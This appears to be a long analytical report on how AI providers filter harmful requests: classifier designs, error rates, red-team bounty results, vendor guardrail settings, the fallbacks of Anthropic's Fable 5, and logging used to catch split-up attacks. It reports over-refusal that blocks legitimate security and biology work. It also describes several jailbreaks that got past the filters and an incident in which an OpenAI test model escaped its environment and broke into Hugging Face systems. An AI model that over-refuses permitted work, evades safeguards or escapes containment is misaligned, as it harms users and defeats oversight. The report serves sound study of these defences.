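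Trained refusal is also fairly weak against determined attackers. Sharma and colleagues tested models on a sample of prompts from red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses. A model with no safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of the prompts, compared with about 14% for a model trained to refuse. Adding an input classifier cut the figure to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%. Even the unprotected model's figure was low, probably because the red-teamers had often changed the meaning of their questions to get past the safeguards.

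### Checking the question, the answer or both

An input check can stop a request before the model uses any computation on it, but a check on the finished answer can use more information. *SelfGrader* (2026) reports tests in which the guard model Llama Guard flagged 5.40% of harmless prompts when it ran before the answer and 1.00% when it ran afterwards. However, checking the finished answer means users see nothing until the whole answer is complete.

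Checking the answer as it streams avoids most of this wait, but the classifier must score the text before it has seen the rest. The same opening paragraph on laboratory chemistry could lead to a safety lesson or to instructions for a weapon. If developers label every token of an answer containing weapon instructions as harmful, the classifier learns to flag harmless openings. Cunningham and colleagues address this by giving the highest-scoring tokens the most weight in training. They also average the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word does not end a conversation.

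The operator can briefly hold back each piece of text until its score arrives. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, measured the slowdown this causes with a probe on Beam, a model from Reflection AI. With 64 users at once, the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds and total output fell by 4.8%. Giving the probe its own graphics processor reduced the loss of output to 0.6%.

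Blocking also depends on the software around the classifier. During Anthropic's 2025 tests, a fault let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. One red-teamer reported what appeared to be a complete success, but Anthropic traced it to this fault.

Some answers look harmless without the question that prompted them. Anthropic's earlier system used one classifier for questions and another for answers, and attackers exploited the fact that neither read the two together. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which checks the question first and then checks it together with the answer as the answer is generated. It still examines only one conversation at a time, so it can miss harm that someone spreads over many.

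### Error rates when harm is rare

Three rates describe a classifier's performance. The true-positive rate, also called recall, is the share of harmful requests it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests it flags. Precision is the share of flagged requests that are harmful.

Precision depends on how common harmful requests are as well as on the classifier. If h is the harmful share of all requests,

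precision = (true-positive rate × h) / (true-positive rate × h + false-positive rate × (1 − h)).

In a hypothetical example, an operator receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It therefore flags 95 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, so its precision is just under 1%. If the operator closed the account behind every flag, more than 99 out of 100 closures would be mistakes.

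Suppose the operator sends every flagged request to a second classifier that uses more compute, and blocks only the requests that both classifiers flag. The second classifier flags 95% of the requests that the first flagged correctly and 1% of those it flagged by mistake.

| Stage | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 100 | 9,999,900 | – |
| Flagged by the first check | 95 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
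| Flagged by both checks | about 90 | about 100 | 47% |

The second classifier reads about one request in a thousand, so it could cost 100 times as much per request as the first and still add only a tenth to the total bill. The operator loses some recall, since about ten harmful requests now get through instead of five.

These figures assume that the two classifiers make mistakes independently. This is optimistic, because harmless requests that confuse the first classifier are probably more likely than others to confuse the second. The technician's question, for example, might look suspicious to both. If the second classifier kept 10% of the false flags instead of 1%, about 1,000 would remain and precision would be about 8%.

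Different kinds of classifier may make more independent mistakes than classifiers of the same kind. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a separate classifier were less closely correlated than those of two separate classifiers, and that combining a probe with a classifier stopped more attacks. They tested this on attempted jailbreaks, so the result may not hold for harmless questions.

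Operators can make the first check much more sensitive than in the example, because a flag only leads to a second look. Anthropic's 2026 system sends about 5.5% of traffic to its second stage. Kramár and colleagues let a probe decide the clear cases and pass the uncertain ones, about 8%, to a language model. The combination made fewer weighted errors than either alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. OpenAI also monitors its internal AI agents in layers. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists probes first, then a reviewing model, then investigating agents, and finally people.

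Requiring two flags before blocking reduces false positives. Operators can instead block when either check raises a flag, as in a system with separate input and output filters. This catches more harm but adds the false positives of both. To measure what the second filter contributes, testers must run it on attacks that the first one missed, as *GuardrailAgent* (2026) does with its output check.

### Anthropic's first system

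Sharma and colleagues wanted to prevent universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that work on nearly every question in a dangerous field. A non-expert who wants to build a weapon needs correct answers at many steps, so an attack that works only occasionally is much less useful. Sharma and colleagues use a simplified model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, so the chance of getting one at all of ten steps is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. This calculation is better as an illustration of why universal jailbreaks matter than as an estimate of the protection, because it treats the steps as independent and real attackers can retry a hard step.

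The 2025 paper reports on two systems, and its best-known results come from both. The first was a prototype covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that answered ten test questions. It estimates that 183 of them were active and that they spent more than 3,000 hours on the task. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model. The most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six questions across all their reports.

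The prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude's website, which made it too strict to be useful as a product. It blocked the attackers but also a great many ordinary users. Several of the highest-scoring reports succeeded mainly by exploiting weaknesses in the automatic grader, and they contained less useful information than expected from their scores.

The second system used smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted content, and it covered only chemical weapons. Anthropic tested it with automated attacks, including kinds absent from the training data. The classifiers reduced the attacks' success rate from 86% with trained refusal alone to less than 5%. They also raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. Refusals rose more on questions about chemistry. When Anthropic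 applied the improved method to all four kinds of weapon, the system refused about 1.74% of traffic.

The red-teamers never attacked this more practical system directly. The paper is therefore good evidence that a very strict filter can withstand thousands of hours of human attack, and that a usable one can stop most automated attacks. It doesn't show whether a usable filter could withstand skilled human attackers.

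### The cheaper successor

Cunningham and colleagues gave four systems to red-teamers. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got a system to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| System | Computing cost (first row = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
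|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The last system guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. Red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts to get past it over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover, and no attack that got the model to answer all eight questions. Anthropic measured refusals by running the system on a month of real traffic without letting it block anything.

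Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* puts the added computation at about 1%, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 system. The improvement in security is less certain than this reduction because vulnerabilities were rare. At the rate of the design in the first row, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four vulnerabilities instead of one, and a difference that small could be chance. Anthropic also changed the bounties and questions partway through the series.

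Cunningham and colleagues contrast their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but the two are not directly comparable, because the earlier figure is a share of conversations and theirs is a share of queries. Their own version of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. At a rate of 0.05%, the operator in the worked example would still refuse 5,000 of its 10 million requests a day. Only 100 of the 10 million are harmful, so at most 2% of those refusals could be correct.

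A filter that stops most attackers can also fail against the most skilled ones. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier system in the third row, but they needed automated tools and a lot of effort. A later research digest, *AI Safety at the Frontier*, reports the first fully automated universal jailbreak of Constitutional Classifiers. Rate limits can slow such automated attacks.

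Some attacks also make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks on graduate-level science questions, and the model's accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other. An attacker may therefore get past the filter but receive wrong instructions, though the difference between the two results suggests that better attacks would reduce accuracy less.

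### Filters for cyberattacks

Defenders' requests often resemble attackers', so Kramár and colleagues tested probes and language models on Google's Gemini with several kinds of prompt, including harmless security questions chosen to look suspicious.

| Type of prompt | Error | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests | Wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
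| Harmless security questions | Wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short requests for attacks | Missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attack requests that another model had disguised | Missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Running the probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as running the language model, and the probe was nearly as accurate by the researchers' weighted measure. It wrongly flagged security questions about ten times as often as ordinary ones, a difference that a single false-positive rate would hide. Neither classifier was reliable against disguised requests, and Kramár and colleagues say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. Google has used the findings to put probes into its public Gemini services.

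How a probe combines its scores can greatly affect how many attacks it misses. One that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of attack requests in very long prompts, because the harmless text outweighed the harmful part. The selected probe used the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens and missed 3%.

Alfano and colleagues tried to find the exact part of a long session where harm occurs. They divided recorded sessions of AI agents into pieces and had a language model label each piece as harmful or harmless. They set their probe's threshold so that it would flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set. In new sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of the harmful pieces, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a general language model used as a classifier. When they lowered the limit to 1%, the probe caught only 65.0%.

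Most of the probe's lead disappears if the aim is only to detect whether a session contains any harm. The probe caught 94.1% of harmful sessions and Kimi K3 caught 92.6%. The comparison also favours the probe, because its training labels came from the same procedure as the labels used to grade it. On single questions from another benchmark, Kimi K3 caught slightly fewer harmful requests than the probe (75.5% against 78.7%) but flagged only about half as many harmless ones. The probe's clearest advantage is therefore in long sessions where an operator wants to block one harmful action and let the rest continue.

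The same probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, far below the 5% limit, because ordinary programming is easier to recognise as harmless than the validation sessions were. When the researchers replayed recorded attacks on Beam, the probe reduced the share that succeeded unflagged from 8.27% to 0.56%. The attackers had not known about the probe, so they could not have adapted to it.

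### Guard models and over-refusal

Operators and application builders who don't train their own classifiers can use guard models. Researchers test these for missed attacks and for over-refusal, the blocking of harmless requests. Many of the comparisons come from papers that propose a new guard and report that it outperformed others. *SelfGrader*, for example, reports a false positive rate of zero for its own method on one model and nearly 100% for two competitors. A filter with a rate that high is unusable, but its designers might have chosen different settings.

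A low false-positive rate is not enough to recommend a guard, because the guard may just be permissive. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) tested three guards on 1,805 harmless prompts. Llama Guard rejected 33, and the other two rejected one and three, but Llama Guard also stopped more attacks.

Published rates for Llama Guard itself vary widely:

| Test | Version or setting | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
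| *GuardrailAgent* | Llama Guard 4 | 0.1% |
| *SelfGrader* | Llama Guard, after the answer | 1.00% |
| *HE-Guardrail* | Llama Guard, before the answer | 1.83% |
| *Safety Reconstructed* | Llama Guard 4, prompts with three suspicious words | 2.65% |
| *SelfGrader* | Llama Guard, before the answer | 5.40% |

These figures come from tests that used different versions and prompts and ran the guard at different points, so none of them can serve as the guard's true error rate. Rankings can also change between tests. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark that compares 18 guard models on questions, reasoning and answers, found severe over-refusal in the ShieldGemma family, but ShieldGemma produced no false positives on the harmless prompts with suspicious words in *Safety Reconstructed*.

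Over-refusal tests use harmless prompts that look dangerous, so they exaggerate how often a guard would interrupt ordinary users. *PGuard* (2026) reports that most versions of its guard flagged about 14 or 15% of the questions in two over-refusal tests, but between 3.7% and 5.1% of harmless questions from real text traffic. General guards like this one cover many more subjects than Anthropic's weapons classifiers, which partly explains why they flag more. Even at a rate of 3.7%, a guard that blocked every question it flagged would stop about 370,000 harmless requests a day at the operator in the worked example, compared with the 10,000 assumed there.

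## Request-filtering systems in use

Companies that sell access to models use similar classifiers but differ in who decides what to block. Some leave nearly every choice to the customer. Others write the policy themselves, and a customer who dislikes it has to apply for an exemption or use a different model.

### Who sets the rules

Amazon sells a filter called Bedrock Guardrails, which customers of its Bedrock cloud service configure themselves. Amazon supplies ready-made categories such as hate and violence. Customers decide how strictly to apply each one and can describe other forbidden topics in ordinary language. For example, a bank could stop its chatbot from giving investment advice, which a model developer would probably not want to ban for everyone.

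OpenAI's Moderation API is a free classifier that customers call separately from the model. It returns a score for each of several kinds of harmful content but doesn't block anything, so the customer's software has to act on the scores. Google builds filters into its Gemini service. Customers can set thresholds for harassment, hate speech, sexual content and dangerous content, but they cannot switch off certain other filters, such as the one for material that endangers children.

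Anthropic gives customers the fewest choices. It writes the policy, runs the classifiers on its own servers and does not let developers change the thresholds.

Gateways offer a filter that works the same way whichever company's model is behind it. Liao's *Keep AI interactions secure and risk-free with Guardrails in AI Gateway* describes Cloudflare's version. The customer chooses whether to check prompts, replies or both, and whether to ignore, flag or block each category of content. Cloudflare scores the text with Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta. In Liao's example, someone asks an OpenAI model how to steal company data undetected. Llama Guard classes the prompt as non-violent crime, and the gateway returns the message "Prompt blocked due to security configurations". The prompt never reaches OpenAI, so the customer pays only Cloudflare, for running the filter.

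Databricks' *Governance for model serving endpoints (legacy)* describes a similar gateway, which Databricks now recommends replacing with a newer one. The legacy gateway combines an earlier version of Llama Guard with a tool that looks for personal data such as card and social security numbers. Databricks warns that the tool may miss some of this data and mainly covers US formats.

| System | Who defines the categories | What the customer can change | What comes back after a block |
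|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Amazon, plus the customer's own topics | Strictness of each category; forbidden topics | A message the customer has written |
| OpenAI Moderation API | OpenAI | Whether to use it and how to act on its scores | Whatever the customer's app displays |
| Google safety settings | Google | Thresholds for four categories | A code for the reason, which the app has to explain |
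| Anthropic's classifiers | Anthropic | Refusal or fallback; looser settings only after approval | A marked refusal, or an answer that names the weaker model |
| Cloudflare's gateway | Meta, through Llama Guard | Which categories to ignore, flag or block | A standard message |
| Databricks' older gateway | Meta, through Llama Guard | Whether to use the filters | A default message |

Gateway customers can switch a Llama Guard category off but cannot redefine it. A hospital's app may therefore apply definitions from a company with which the hospital has no contract. Liao says Cloudflare plans to let customers create their own categories.

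Users learn very little from these messages. Cloudflare's message does not name the category, although the customer can find it in the gateway's log. Someone whose question fails inside an app may not be able to tell whether the app's builder, the gateway, the cloud host or the model's developer stopped it, and so may not know where to complain.

### When the filter itself fails

The server that runs a classifier can crash or respond too slowly. The surrounding software must then either let requests through unchecked, which engineers call failing open, or block them all, which they call failing closed. Failing open keeps the app working but removes the protection, possibly without anyone noticing. If the software fails closed, a fault in the filter makes the whole app unavailable.

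Customers who use OpenAI's Moderation API decide what happens to a request when the classifier doesn't respond, because their own code calls it. When the filter is part of the service, the company that runs the service decides. Neither Liao nor Databricks specifies what happens to a request when Llama Guard doesn't respond. Databricks does disclose that its filter depends on other models it hosts and is therefore unavailable in regions without them.

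Some filters also check only part of the traffic. Models increasingly work as agents that call functions, meaning outside software such as a database search. When a model calls a function behind Databricks' older gateway, the guardrails check only the final answer, not the function's requests or intermediate results. Cloudflare's filter handles only text.

Anthropic's filter for Claude Opus 5, a model one step below the company's most capable, covers much more. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, it checks everything the model reads, including files, search results and the output of connected tools. This closes the gap but creates many more chances for false alarms. A programmer asking about page layout could trigger the filter because an old file in the same project contains an exploit (code that takes advantage of a security flaw).

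### Four categories of cybersecurity request

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026, has the best-documented filters. It uses the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5, so it depends on filters to limit what the public can do with that model. A government order later took Fable offline. When it returned in July, Anthropic published a list of what its cybersecurity classifiers were supposed to block.

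| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing malware or ransomware; sabotaging power or water systems; hiding from security software | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised trial attacks); writing exploits; finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good users |
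| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems; finding flaws that other tools can already find; testing encryption protocols for research | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Secure coding; debugging; installing patches; investigating an attack; taking malware apart to study it | Allow; a block is probably a false positive |

Anthropic separates the first two categories by comparing how useful a capability is to attackers with how useful it is to defenders. Defenders also try to evade security software to test it, but Anthropic prohibits help with evasion because attackers use it so often and it can do so much harm.

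The daily work of many professionals falls into the high-risk category. A classifier can't distinguish a legitimate test attack from a crime using the text of a request, because the difference lies in who is carrying out the attack and whether the system's owner has agreed to it.

Anthropic wanted to block only searches for flaws that no other widely available model could identify. If many widely available models can find a flaw, attackers can find it too, and defenders gain from having Fable find it first. This principle is sensible but hard to apply. A request to check a program for mistakes looks the same whether the worst mistake is obvious or deeply hidden, and nobody knows which it is until someone has looked. Which flaws qualify also changes whenever a competitor releases a better model.

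These classifiers do not cover fraud that does not involve malware, cheating in games, solving captchas or stealing from cryptocurrency wallets. Anthropic has separate classifiers for some of these and does not consider others harmful.

### The enlarged safety margin

In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says it made the safety margin much larger than in any earlier launch, accepting that this would block many more harmless requests. A larger margin gives some protection against jailbreaks because an attacker who gets slightly past the classifier may reach only requests inside the margin, which are probably harmless, and would need a better method to reach anything dangerous.

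Complaints began almost immediately. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* reports that Valentina Palmiotti, head of offensive security research at IBM, said Fable rejected anything even slightly related to security, including a request to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, another security specialist, said that asking for secure code was enough to trigger the safeguards. Anthropic's later list classes both security news and secure coding as benign. If the reports are accurate, these blocks were errors by Anthropic's own standard, though Anthropic had predicted such errors.

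The classifiers check requests in two stages, first with a probe and then with a second classifier. At launch they covered biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and attempts at distillation. Anthropic also limited help with building highly capable AI. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic soon revised that limit so that users would be notified whenever the system refused such a request or passed it to a weaker model.

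### What the fallback does

When a classifier flagged a request to Fable 5, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user got a notice. Anthropic argued that an answer from Opus was a far better experience than a refusal. This is probably true for a programmer whose harmless request set off the filter, since Opus 4.8 had been Anthropic's best generally available model until Fable 5's release.

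The arrangement is safe only if the weaker model cannot do much harm. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 lacked the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. But Opus was fairly easy to misuse for simpler ones. In an internal test, an automated attacker had 400 turns to get help with a short offensive task and could go back and try again after a block. It succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% of the time against Opus 4.8, according to SC Media. Most of the tasks were simple, and some involved only encrypting files on a remote server.

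The fallback therefore withholds Fable's additional ability but may still give an attacker some help. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a blog post about the next version, paddo (2026) reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests of that version ran on the fallback model. This would be expected if the filter works as designed, but it means that the overall risk depends on the fallback model's safeguards as well as Fable's.

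Human testers had mixed results against Fable's filters. In a public bounty programme, participants made about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. They found no universal jailbreak and two narrow ones, both for simpler tasks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, developed a jailbreak for single questions about finding and exploiting flaws within a few hours. After about two days, the institute got the model to take several malicious steps in a row, but did not complete a long attack. It warned that these figures do not measure how robust the filters were, because its testing time was too short and its methods were too new.

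Another tester, Trajectory Labs, took five days to get Opus 4.8 to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser. The model was protected by an earlier version of Fable's filters. Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks told SC Media that such protections were "speed bumps rather than barricades". The five days and the few hours both fit that description, though a delay helps more if the operator notices the attacker in that time and closes the account.

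### How many sessions the filters affected

In the launch announcement, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. A session can contain many requests, so this is not a false-positive rate per request. Suppose every session has 50 requests and each has the same independent chance p of triggering the filter. Then

1 − (1 − p)^50 = 0.05,

which gives a p of about 0.1%. Real flags are not independent, because a conversation about security is likely to trigger the filter more than once.

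The average also doesn't show how interruptions are distributed among users. If 4% of sessions concerned security or biology and the filters interrupted all of them, the overall rate could still be below 5%. A malware analyst might see a fallback every morning even if a novelist never saw one. The figure also includes correct blocks, though these were presumably a small share, since Anthropic had chosen to block so many harmless requests.

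Filters also affect benchmark scores. When Fable came back in July, some users thought Anthropic had made the model worse. According to paddo, an outside testing company found within a day that the model was unchanged and that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* points out that testers could not easily get around this, because the public cannot use the model without the filters, and scores measured with them may be out of date as soon as Anthropic adjusts a threshold.

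Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the filtered model, Fable 5.1, scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming by AI agents, while the less restricted Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. paddo attributes the whole gap to cybersecurity filters interrupting unrelated tasks. In its note, Anthropic says more cautiously that weaker models completed the tasks in which safeguards intervened, and that this probably lowered Fable's scores.

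Safeguards can reduce performance more when there is no fallback. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Fable 5 scored zero on every task that the safeguards interrupted. Its overall score was 17.1%, compared with 26.9% for Opus 5, which is cheaper and usually less capable. The interruptions may not explain all of this difference.

### The classifier added in July

Before the government order, researchers at Amazon got past Fable's filters and had the model identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then gave the same problems to other models and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could all find the flaws. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration.

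Anthropic concluded that the technique exposed none of Fable's special abilities and reached only into the safety margin. Before putting Fable back online, it nevertheless worked closely with the government to train a new classifier to block the behaviour. The classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases. According to Anthropic, researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong.

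The 99% figure covers one known technique, so it does not indicate how the classifier would perform against a different one. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but does not give a figure for the increase. By its own account, it made the product worse for programmers in order to withhold something that several other models would have provided. The change may still have been worthwhile if Fable could not have returned without it, but that benefit is political and gives little indication of how many attacks the classifier prevents.

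### Biology: from a broad block to a narrower one

Anthropic's earlier biology classifiers blocked a short list of questions related to weapons. Anthropic said it extended them with Fable because well-funded groups might seek help with dangerous research and because models had become better at doing real scientific work.

Anthropic illustrated the second reason with adeno-associated viruses, which researchers use to carry gene therapies into cells. It asked its models to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell, using unpublished data from Dyno Therapeutics. Mythos-class models did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. This ability could help someone develop a treatment or design a dangerous virus.

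Anthropic had no filter that could reliably distinguish the two uses, so at launch it sent almost all biology queries to an older model, Opus 4.8. It considered delaying Fable until it had a better filter, but estimated that this would take weeks or months. Most customers wanted Fable for other work and benefited from the earlier launch, but those with biology questions paid for the more expensive model and usually got answers from Opus 4.8.

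In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that revising its classifier had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Over several weeks, staff had rewritten the classifier's constitution, the written policy it learns from, and described permitted uses in detail. They asked internal and external experts to comment on the changes, produced new training data from the revised policy, and retrained the classifier. They then checked that it still generally caught harmful requests and dual-use research.

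Users could now get Fable's help with laboratory results, symptoms and coursework, and clinicians could get more support with their work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, which by then was Opus 5.

Loosening filters on these subjects is hard because legitimate work often involves the dangerous material itself. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom components that make blood pressure collapse. A filter that blocked every request about producing such substances would also block requests from this kind of medical research.

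Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the original blocks had become a running joke and that some sessions had stopped mid-task. One observer joked that even the revised model wouldn't explain how babies are made. A technician's question about a bacterial culture would almost certainly have gone to Opus in June. After August, either Fable 5 or Opus might answer it, because the question resembles a classroom exercise but comes from someone doing laboratory work.

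Anthropic has used the 85% figure for two different measures. In August, it applied the figure to all biology-related fallbacks. In September, it said that the same update made the classifier fire 85% less often on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The first would be a greater achievement because it also includes the professional questions that Fable still diverts. Neither announcement gives the share of harmful requests that the classifier missed before and after the change. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from a more accurate classifier and how much from a more permissive policy.

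### What later versions changed

Fable 5.1, released on September 1, 2026, changed the cybersecurity policy as well as the classifier. Users could now ask it to look for software flaws, including the difficult ones that Anthropic had wanted to block in July. It still sent requests for penetration testing, exploit writing and the scanning of binaries (compiled programs without the readable source code) to Opus. Anthropic does not explain the restriction on binaries, but a likely reason is that anyone can obtain the binary of a program on sale, while people who have the source code of a private product usually work on it.

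Anthropic expected users of its coding tool to see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session than with Fable 5's previous safeguards. In the same announcement, it also calls this a 60% reduction in false positives and says that it comes partly from allowing searches for flaws. The figure therefore combines better classification with a change in what counts as a violation. For example, blocking a search for a very well-hidden flaw was correct under the July policy but counted as a mistake from September.

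Anthropic says in its technical report on Fable 5.1 that it kept a wider safety margin because the model was more capable in cybersecurity, and that the model's safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

Fable 5.2 followed on November 9. In *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests and that Anthropic considered its safeguards as strong as the previous model's. If this reduction and the earlier 60% reduction applied to the same kinds of request, Fable 5.2 would interrupt users about 18% as often as Fable 5 did (0.40 × 0.45). The two figures may come from different kinds of traffic, so 18% only roughly indicates the trend.

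Anthropic still redirects flagged requests to other models. Its *Claude Fable 5.2* states that in most Claude applications, flagged cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5. As both models age, users whose requests are redirected get a model further behind Anthropic's best. In June, flagged cybersecurity requests went to Opus 4.8, which had been Anthropic's best public model the day before, and they still went there in November, after Anthropic had released Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

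### Do the filters hinder defenders more than attackers?

*The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), written for Cisco's security research group, Talos, argues that refusals by hosted models hinder security analysts more than attackers. When a hosted model refuses to unscramble a piece of malware or explain a working exploit, an analyst has to do the job by hand, and during an attack there may be no time for that. Attackers can choose an open-weight model with fewer restrictions or remove the refusals from one. Bianco adds that state-sponsored groups moved to models on their own computers after developers banned them from hosted ones.

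Bianco's main example is an incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI had removed the model's guardrails for the test. Hugging Face's usual cloud model refused to help investigate, so the company switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2. The switch delayed its response. Bianco points out that most organisations lack the expertise to make such a switch during an emergency.

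Bianco's account of this single incident omits the name of the model that refused and the length of the delay. The example is still serious because the people asking for help were the victims and had an obvious reason to examine malicious code.

Part of the problem Bianco describes is misclassification. Anthropic's list for Fable classes incident response and malware study as benign, so refusing those requests would be a mistake that a better classifier could correct. Google DeepMind's tests on Gemini suggest that such mistakes are common. Better classification would not help with requests involving exploits, because the operator intends to block them unless it knows who is asking.

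Bianco also argues that open-weight models have closed most of the reasoning gap that used to make the filters worth tolerating. The gap in cybersecurity was still six to seven months in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. An attacker who chooses an unfiltered model therefore gives up some ability, as does a defender whose request goes from Fable to Opus 4.8. On blocked tasks, the filters may leave both using models of an earlier generation, and defenders have an advantage only if they can get approval for the unrestricted model.

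The developers' reply relies on this approval and on the filters improving over time. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Axios at the launch that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" and expected fewer harmless requests to fall back as testing continued, which is what happened in later versions. SC Media reported that Anthropic had also predicted that other companies might release models as capable as Mythos with fewer protections within six to twelve months. If so, the filters can only delay attackers' access to these abilities. The delay is useful if defenders use it to repair software, but blocking their ordinary work leaves them less time to do so.

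The balance between interrupting legitimate work and preventing attacks is hard to measure, because nobody can count the attacks that a filter discouraged, although operators can count interruptions. The Amazon episode shows that a block can achieve very little when much weaker models can do the same work. Fable's results in automated attacks suggest that a filter can also make a large difference to what an attacker gets from a particular model. Bianco recommends that security teams monitor how often their models refuse, which would at least quantify the effect on defenders.

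OpenAI faces the same dispute, but it can cut off a whole organisation's access to the model after repeated flags. A series of false positives could therefore harm a security firm more than Fable's fallback would. OpenAI also seems to offer a separate model for security work, since Anthropic lists one called GPT-6 Cyber in a benchmark comparison.

Verification comes too late for a team that first discovers the filter during an attack, since even Anthropic's fastest tier has a two-day target for decisions. Teams need to apply in advance, and should keep another model ready in case the one they are approved to use still refuses.

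## Keeping records of requests to detect misuse

The classifiers described so far check one request or one conversation at a time. Someone can spread a harmful project over many requests or several accounts so that each part looks harmless. Operators therefore store prompts and replies, often for 30 days, and search them for patterns. In June 2026 Anthropic made this storage mandatory for its strongest models, and some of its largest customers objected.

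### Harm that no single request reveals

In January 2025 a man set off a bomb in a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel. One person died and seven were injured. The man had used ChatGPT while preparing, but *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) points out that he did not ask it how to build a bomb. According to press reports, he asked about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. People with harmless purposes, such as hunters and tourists, also ask about ammunition and fireworks.

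Organised attackers deliberately split harmful operations into small tasks that look harmless. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) cites a campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, in which attackers used Claude's coding tool against thirty targets. They made the tasks resemble defensive security work, and Anthropic recognised the campaign only by combining evidence from separate sessions.

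*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) formally distinguishes direct harm from decomposition attacks. Let c₁, …, cₜ be the messages so far and H the set of harmful aims. The record contains direct harm if at least one message cᵢ, taken alone, realises some aim h in H. In a decomposition attack, no single message does so, but the messages together do.

The benchmark also assumes that H can't be known in advance. An operator can't list every harmful aim beforehand, so it will recognise some kinds of misuse only after the requests have passed its filter. If it has deleted those requests by then, it can't search them for other people who were doing the same thing.

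A longer record also helps when each request contains only weak evidence. Suppose a classifier marks as mildly suspicious 1% of ordinary requests and 5% of requests from people preparing a cyberattack. Over 200 requests, an ordinary account will average two suspicious requests and an attacker's account ten. If the operator flags every account with eight or more, it will catch about 79% of the attackers and wrongly flag about 0.1% of the ordinary accounts.

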